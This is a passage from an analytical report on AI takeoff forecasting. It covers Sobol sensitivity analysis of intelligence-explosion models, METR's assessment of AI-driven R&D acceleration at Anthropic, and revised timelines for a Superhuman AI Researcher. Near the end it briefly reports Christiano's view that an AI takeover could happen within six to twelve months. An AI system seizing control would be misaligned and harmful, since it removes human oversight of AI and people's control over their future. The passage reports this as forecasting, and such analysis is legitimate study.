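The distribution for efficiency growth combines four estimates. The one with the most weight is based on the falling price of running AI models that reach a fixed score on a science test, and implies 3.2-fold growth a year. The estimates for training language models and vision systems imply about 2.7-fold and 2.5-fold growth a year, respectively. The fourth includes only improvements that work equally well at every scale of training, and implies growth of about 9% a year.

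With growth that slow, r_E would be about 0.1 and no draw would produce an explosion. Tadepalli averages the four rates and spreads the draws around the average, so the simulation almost never draws a value as low as 9%, the lowest estimate. If the simulation instead picked one of the four sources at random for each draw, using Tadepalli's weights, r_E would be above 1 in about 57% of the draws, almost the same as the 56% that Tadepalli reports.

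That estimate is not enough on its own, for two reasons. Methods that depend on scale still bring some gains when the size of training runs stays fixed. The estimate also comes from training, while Tadepalli's condition concerns the cost of running AI. But the price-based estimate has weaknesses too, since it covers a small set of open models over a short period.

### Which input explains the outcome

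Tadepalli uses Sobol indices to find out which inputs matter most. The Sobol index of an input is the share of the variance in the result that would vanish, on average, if the analyst learned that input exactly:

S_i = 1 − E[Var(Y | x_i)] / Var(Y)

Here Y is the result, x_i is the input, and Var(Y | x_i) is the variance that remains once x_i is known. E is the average over all the values x_i might take. In Tadepalli's analysis, Y is 1 if a draw produces an explosion and 0 if it doesn't, so Var(Y) is p(1−p), where p is now the share of draws with an explosion.

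Suppose an input is equally likely to be high or low, and that an explosion occurs in 85% of the draws when it is high and in 15% when it is low. Half the draws produce an explosion, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Once the analyst knows the input, the variance falls to 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, whether the input is high or low. Learning the input would therefore remove about half the variance, which gives an index of about 0.49.

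| Input | Sobol index |
|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.45 |
| Growth of research input | 0.11 |
| How quickly long tasks become rare (k) | 0.02 |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.02 |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.01 |
| Growth of the time horizon | 0.00 |
| All inputs except efficiency growth, learned together | 0.24 |

Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, none produces an explosion. Among the fifth with the fastest, 85% do.

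The single indices add up to 0.61 because some of the uncertainty comes from combinations of inputs. For example, a given rate of efficiency growth may be enough if research input grows slowly but too little if research input grows quickly. Learning the five other inputs together would remove 24% of the variance, so 76% would remain until someone measured efficiency growth. The index of 0.45 for efficiency growth therefore understates how much of the uncertainty depends on it.

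An input with an index of zero can still be important in the real world. If AI's time horizon stopped growing, Tadepalli's capability condition would fail and there would be no explosion. This input's index is zero because METR's data leave only a narrow range for recent growth, and because capability is rarely the condition that fails. Allowing for a change in the trend would widen the range and raise the index.

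### Why 49% and 57% can't be compared

Tadepalli's 49% and Davidson and Houlden's 57% are for different events, so the lower figure does not necessarily reflect more scepticism. Tadepalli counts any self-sustaining acceleration, however slow, including one with an r of 1.05, which could take more than 11 years. Davidson and Houlden count large gains within a year, whether or not progress is accelerating.

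The 49% is more comparable to the share of Davidson and Houlden's draws in which r starts above 1, which is 58% and follows from the chosen range without any simulation. The two figures still differ in meaning because Davidson and Houlden assume full automation from the start, while in Tadepalli's model people always keep some of the tasks.

Neither analysis can rank training time against the other assumptions. Tadepalli's model includes only the computation that runs AI researchers, not the computation for training or experiments, so T, the length of the first training run, has no Sobol index. Davidson and Houlden's model does produce durations, but they don't report how much each input contributes to the variance, and T isn't among the inputs.

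### A variance analysis of the duration

Computing Sobol indices for the time to infinity would fail because the average time never settles, however many draws the analyst adds. Suppose λ − β is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and software efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months. Half the draws reach infinity within 26 months, but 11% take more than ten years, about 1% more than a century, and about 0.1% more than a thousand years. Durations ten times as long are only ten times as rare, so the rare, enormous values keep pulling the average up.

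In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that this happens whenever the range of plausible values extends down to the threshold for acceleration and some of the probability lies close to it. The average duration is then infinite, even if the analyst counts only the draws in which an explosion eventually occurs. The variance is infinite too, so it can't be divided among the inputs. Nearly all published ranges for r include 1, so the problem would affect most realistic analyses.

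An analyst can avoid it by using the logarithm of the duration, which gives extreme values much less weight. For example, take the cycle from the one-at-a-time analysis, in which a company does a month of research, trains for T months, and repeats both steps faster and faster. The logarithm of the total time is

log(1 + T) − log(1 − 2^(−1/N))

One term depends only on T and the other only on N, so their variances add. Suppose T lies between 2 and 6.5 months, the range that fits the evidence on frontier runs, and N lies between 2 and 10, both with log-uniform distributions. T then accounts for 28% of the variance and N for 72%. If better evidence narrowed N to between 3 and 7, T would account for almost 60%.

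These shares come from a very simple model in which training time can keep shrinking forever. A serious analysis would also need a minimum training time, and the time to infinity would then no longer be a usable result. Li and colleagues prove that in their model any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research prevents efficiency from becoming infinite in finite time, which agrees with Ord's result. Instead, the number of doublings so far eventually grows by a factor of r during each delay. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of 100 days, it would eventually grow by 39% every 100 days. The analysis would therefore have to measure the time to a fixed milestone, such as a million-fold gain in efficiency, and include a rule for counting draws that never reach it. One option is to use the reciprocal of the duration, which is zero for those draws.

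The analyst would also have to draw T jointly with the pace of progress before full automation, because companies have reason to keep runs short when software is improving fast. Independent draws would often pair a long run with fast earlier progress, an implausible combination. But when inputs depend on each other, knowing T also gives information about the pace, so the standard indices no longer separate their effects cleanly. The analyst could avoid this by drawing a more basic input, such as how suddenly automation arrives, and calculating both T and the pace from it.

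Some of the variance would remain even if every input were known, because discoveries come at unpredictable times. In Li and colleagues' model, improvements arrive at random, but more often as AI gets better. With Chan and colleagues' values, and improvements that each double efficiency, the average time to infinity is 19 months, with a standard deviation of seven months. If each improvement raises efficiency by only 5%, the standard deviation falls to about a tenth of the average. A duration forecast also needs an assumption about whether progress comes from a few breakthroughs or many small gains, and neither Davidson and Houlden nor Tadepalli makes one.

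## Checking takeoff models against measured acceleration

The ranges in these simulations come mostly from judgement, but forecasters can now test them against data from AI companies. AI already speeds up AI research, so a forecaster can condition on the speed-up observed so far, keeping only the simulated futures that match it at today's date.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, for example, full automation makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast. If researchers found that AI had already made it four times as fast while full automation was still some way off, the analyst would drop every draw below 4, a quarter of the total. Of the remaining draws, 80% would start above the sixfold pace needed to fit three years of progress into one, compared with 60% of the original draws.

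Conditioning only changes how much weight each simulated future gets. It can't add a future that the equations rule out, and it keeps runs that match the observation for the wrong reason. If very few runs match, either something unlikely has happened or the model is wrong.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already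 public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The remaining evidence centres on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Scores rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

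METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. The 80% figure is the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the evidence behind it. METR also found that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it soon might.

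Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a document published in August, it said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

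Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, and the public version has no speed-up figures for individual stages of training, so it doesn't show whether training runs have become shorter or whether they now take up a larger part of each generation.

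### How firm the factor of two is

The estimate depends on the choice of scale. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 one year, 115 the next and 144 the year after. The pace of improvement seems to have almost doubled. If the index counted every point above 115 as half a point, the models would rank in the same order, but the third would score 129.5 and the pace would hardly have changed.

A scale is less arbitrary if it is fitted to how often models succeed on questions of different difficulty, but that requires estimating the difficulty. When METR varied its assumptions, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so the existence of an acceleration is more certain than its size.

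The choice of scale also complicates testing takeoff models, which measure progress in doublings of effective compute. Comparing them with METR's figure requires assuming that a one-point gain on the index corresponds to the same number of doublings at every level.

Anthropic may also be unusual. When METR includes models from all developers, the speed-up falls to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

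The period is also short, and a few models have a large influence on the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models in METR's data count against that reading, because their scores keep rising along a steeper line. dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in a reply to METR, in *dprkay's Shortform*, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

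The difference matters for takeoff because moving to a larger model gives a company a one-time jump, whereas a feedback loop should keep making the slope steeper. A year of data and a handful of models are too little to distinguish the two reliably.

### The filtered AI Futures Model

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues converted METR's findings into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's central figures give the same result. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which makes 1.7 when added to the original pace of 1.

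The AI Futures Project had not expected this. In August, its forecasters had reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Even in Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the group's, a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November had a less than 4% chance. Other forecasters were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year.

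In an earlier check, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and they raised that to about 75% in July. Yet a speed-up of 1.7 times is five months ahead of the same scenario. Both results can be right, because the first covers progress as a whole and the second only AI's contribution to it. But a forecaster who had relied on the first alone would have moved the dates later.

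Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7 times in November, without changing the model's equations or input ranges. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May moved the date later. Most runs that reach 1.7 times by November are still below 1.2 in May, then rise steeply and continue to do so after November. Requiring 1.2 in May favours runs in which the speed-up has grown more gradually.

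Even two measurements leave the future open, as Ord warned about early data in general. Here are four curves that pass through 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November:

| How the AI-driven pace grows | When it reaches ten times the old pace |
|---|---|
| By the same amount every month | early 2035 |
| By the same percentage every month | mid-2029 |
| The part above the old pace keeps doubling, every 3.3 months | November 2027 |
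| As in the growth equation, reaching infinity in January 2028 | November 2027 |

The third curve follows a rule that Lifland and colleagues used for coding in August. They took the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtracted 1, and extrapolated the doubling time of the result.

That curve also depends on METR's estimate, which is in doubt. If Anthropic's pace is only 1.63 times the old pace and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up is 1.5 times. With the figure for May unchanged, the tenfold pace then arrives after 19 months instead of 12. If the pace is instead 1.4 times the old one, METR's figure for all developers, the AI-driven speed-up is about 1.3 times and the tenfold pace takes roughly four years to arrive.

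The same evidence hardly changes Davidson and Houlden's forecast. If software supplied half of past progress and computing power keeps growing as before, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up means software is progressing 2.4 times as fast. Only 7% of the draws fall between 2 and 2.4, and dropping them raises the share that start above the sixfold pace from 60% to 65%. Their range already included what METR found, whereas the AI Futures Model had almost ruled it out.

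### Why the model missed

The model gave the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance, so there is reason to doubt the filtered runs, which are the ones that matched it. In the median filtered run, AI's research taste had reached that of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR found that AI can't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training. That doesn't directly contradict the run's level of taste, since taste is only one of the skills involved, but it suggests that some runs may have reached the right speed-up for the wrong reason. If the real cause is faster coding, the filtered runs start with too much taste and reach the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone too early.

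Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in both the inputs and the equations, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusions. The first possible mistake they list concerns coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder milestone.

Some independent evidence supports a large effect from coding. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. The argument assumes that each line of code is as good as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

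Like the original, the filtered model has no input for training time. The median date in February is about 100 days after the forecast was published, so in roughly half of the matching runs the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives before a 100-day training run started on publication day could finish. A real system that arrived so soon would have to come from a run already under way or from post-training an existing model.

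### Simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered model with several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model, November speed-up only | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| AI speeds up software research by a growing factor for each index point | July or December 2027 |
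| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps rising as it has | late 2027 |
| The speed-up of labour that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

The methods that extrapolate research taste, automation levels and reported labour speed-ups are conservative in one respect, because they all ignore further acceleration from automation. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The method based on index points gives two dates: December if staff reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, so that the whole speed-up has happened since.

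The dates are close together, but they are far from independent because the methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic. If the company's recent progress turns out to be partly a one-off jump, most of the dates would move later.

The forecasters now all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Others who revised their forecasts after METR's report gave quite different dates. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

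### From twice the pace to superintelligence in a year

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the most explicit argument that a twofold speed-up is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. The argument works backwards from the pace of progress to the speed of the researchers:

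1. AI improves through better software and more training compute. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so doubling the overall pace requires software to progress perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. These figures correspond to software having supplied between two thirds and half of earlier progress. Allowing for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
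2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that amount, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster. After several months at the higher pace, maintaining it takes even more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic staff informally report that internal models speed them up about 12 times, which fits well. Cotra compares the effect to giving every researcher ten days to work for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because people on large teams get in one another's way.

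If this acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, gives superintelligence within a year. A toy model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues used as another comparison, also gives about a year if software progress can keep accelerating without more chips. That condition assumes that r is above 1, which is the main point in dispute.

Neither estimate seems to allow for training time. Cotra's three steps include labour, experiments and the growing difficulty of research, but no training run. Lifland and colleagues' summary of Davidson's toy model doesn't mention one either.

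A year has room for fewer than four generations of 100 days each. Between May and November 2026, the AI-driven pace rose from 1.2 to 1.7 times the old pace, or about 20% every 100 days. To reach ten times the old pace by November 2027, it would have to rise by about 60% every 100 days. Either each generation would have to bring a much larger gain than recent ones did, or generations would have to become much shorter. The measured speed-up reflects real training delays, which is an advantage over forecasts based on equations alone. But extending the curve for another year assumes that those delays won't hold progress back more than they do now.

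### Earlier automation and later acceleration

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's report strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, and moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after full automation until AI reaches superintelligence.

Research speeds up while AI takes over tasks from people, but that source of acceleration ends when no tasks are left. After that, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. A company could therefore reach full automation in 2027 with research moving at several times today's pace, then slow down if r is below 1.

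To judge the second conclusion, Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links. The first is that better AI supplies more research labour. The evidence is strongest for this link, because about two years' worth of progress on the index produced much more labour than Davidson had expected.

In the second, more labour produces more research, even though the supply of chips limits experiments. In an earlier version of the essay, Davidson wrote that the speed-up ruled out strong views about bottlenecks that some economists hold. Six days later, he claimed only that it counts against the most extreme view, on which extra labour barely helps. He added that it doesn't test the more plausible view that compute limits progress to several times today's pace.

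Forethought's formula for combining labour and compute supports the cautious version. The next table shows how much labour it would take to make software progress three times as fast, the upper end of Cotra's range, and how much faster progress could then still become:

| ρ | Labour needed for three times the pace | Further speed-up possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 times | no limit |
| −0.2 | 12 times | 11 times |
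| −0.4 | 22 times | 1.9 times |

Staff report a labour speed-up of about 12 times, but that figure is too rough to show which of these rows is right. The same measured acceleration is therefore compatible with a future in which progress can't even double again without more chips. It also doesn't show how much of the progress came from methods that depend on scale.

The third link is that more research produces better AI. If AI research became easier in late 2025 for reasons other than AI labour, that would suggest better returns to research than forecasters had assumed. Davidson points out that those who doubt AI caused the acceleration should conclude that research has become more productive, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. The loop looks stronger whether the cause was AI labour or more productive research. Even so, Davidson finds the evidence far from overwhelming,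 thinks it "could still go either way", and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project appears to be.

### The case that the loop is too weak

In September, before METR's report, Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. This puts its current strength between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the threshold. Most estimates of r for AI software lie between about 0.8 and 1.9, although they don't measure quite the same thing.

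Naam argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks, that large gains on paper bring sharply diminishing returns in practice, and that keeping up even the present pace takes exponentially more resources. If so, companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam still expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology.

Naam also claimed that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's data are good evidence against that, at least for Anthropic and for well-specified tasks, but much weaker evidence against Naam's main claim. Training compute kept growing throughout the period METR studied, and METR's comparison shows only that this growth did not speed up. Naam's threshold is about whether AI could keep up the pace by itself, and we can't tell that from a year in which the other inputs also grew. Naam accepts that the calculation could be wrong, notes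 that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and asks for better data.
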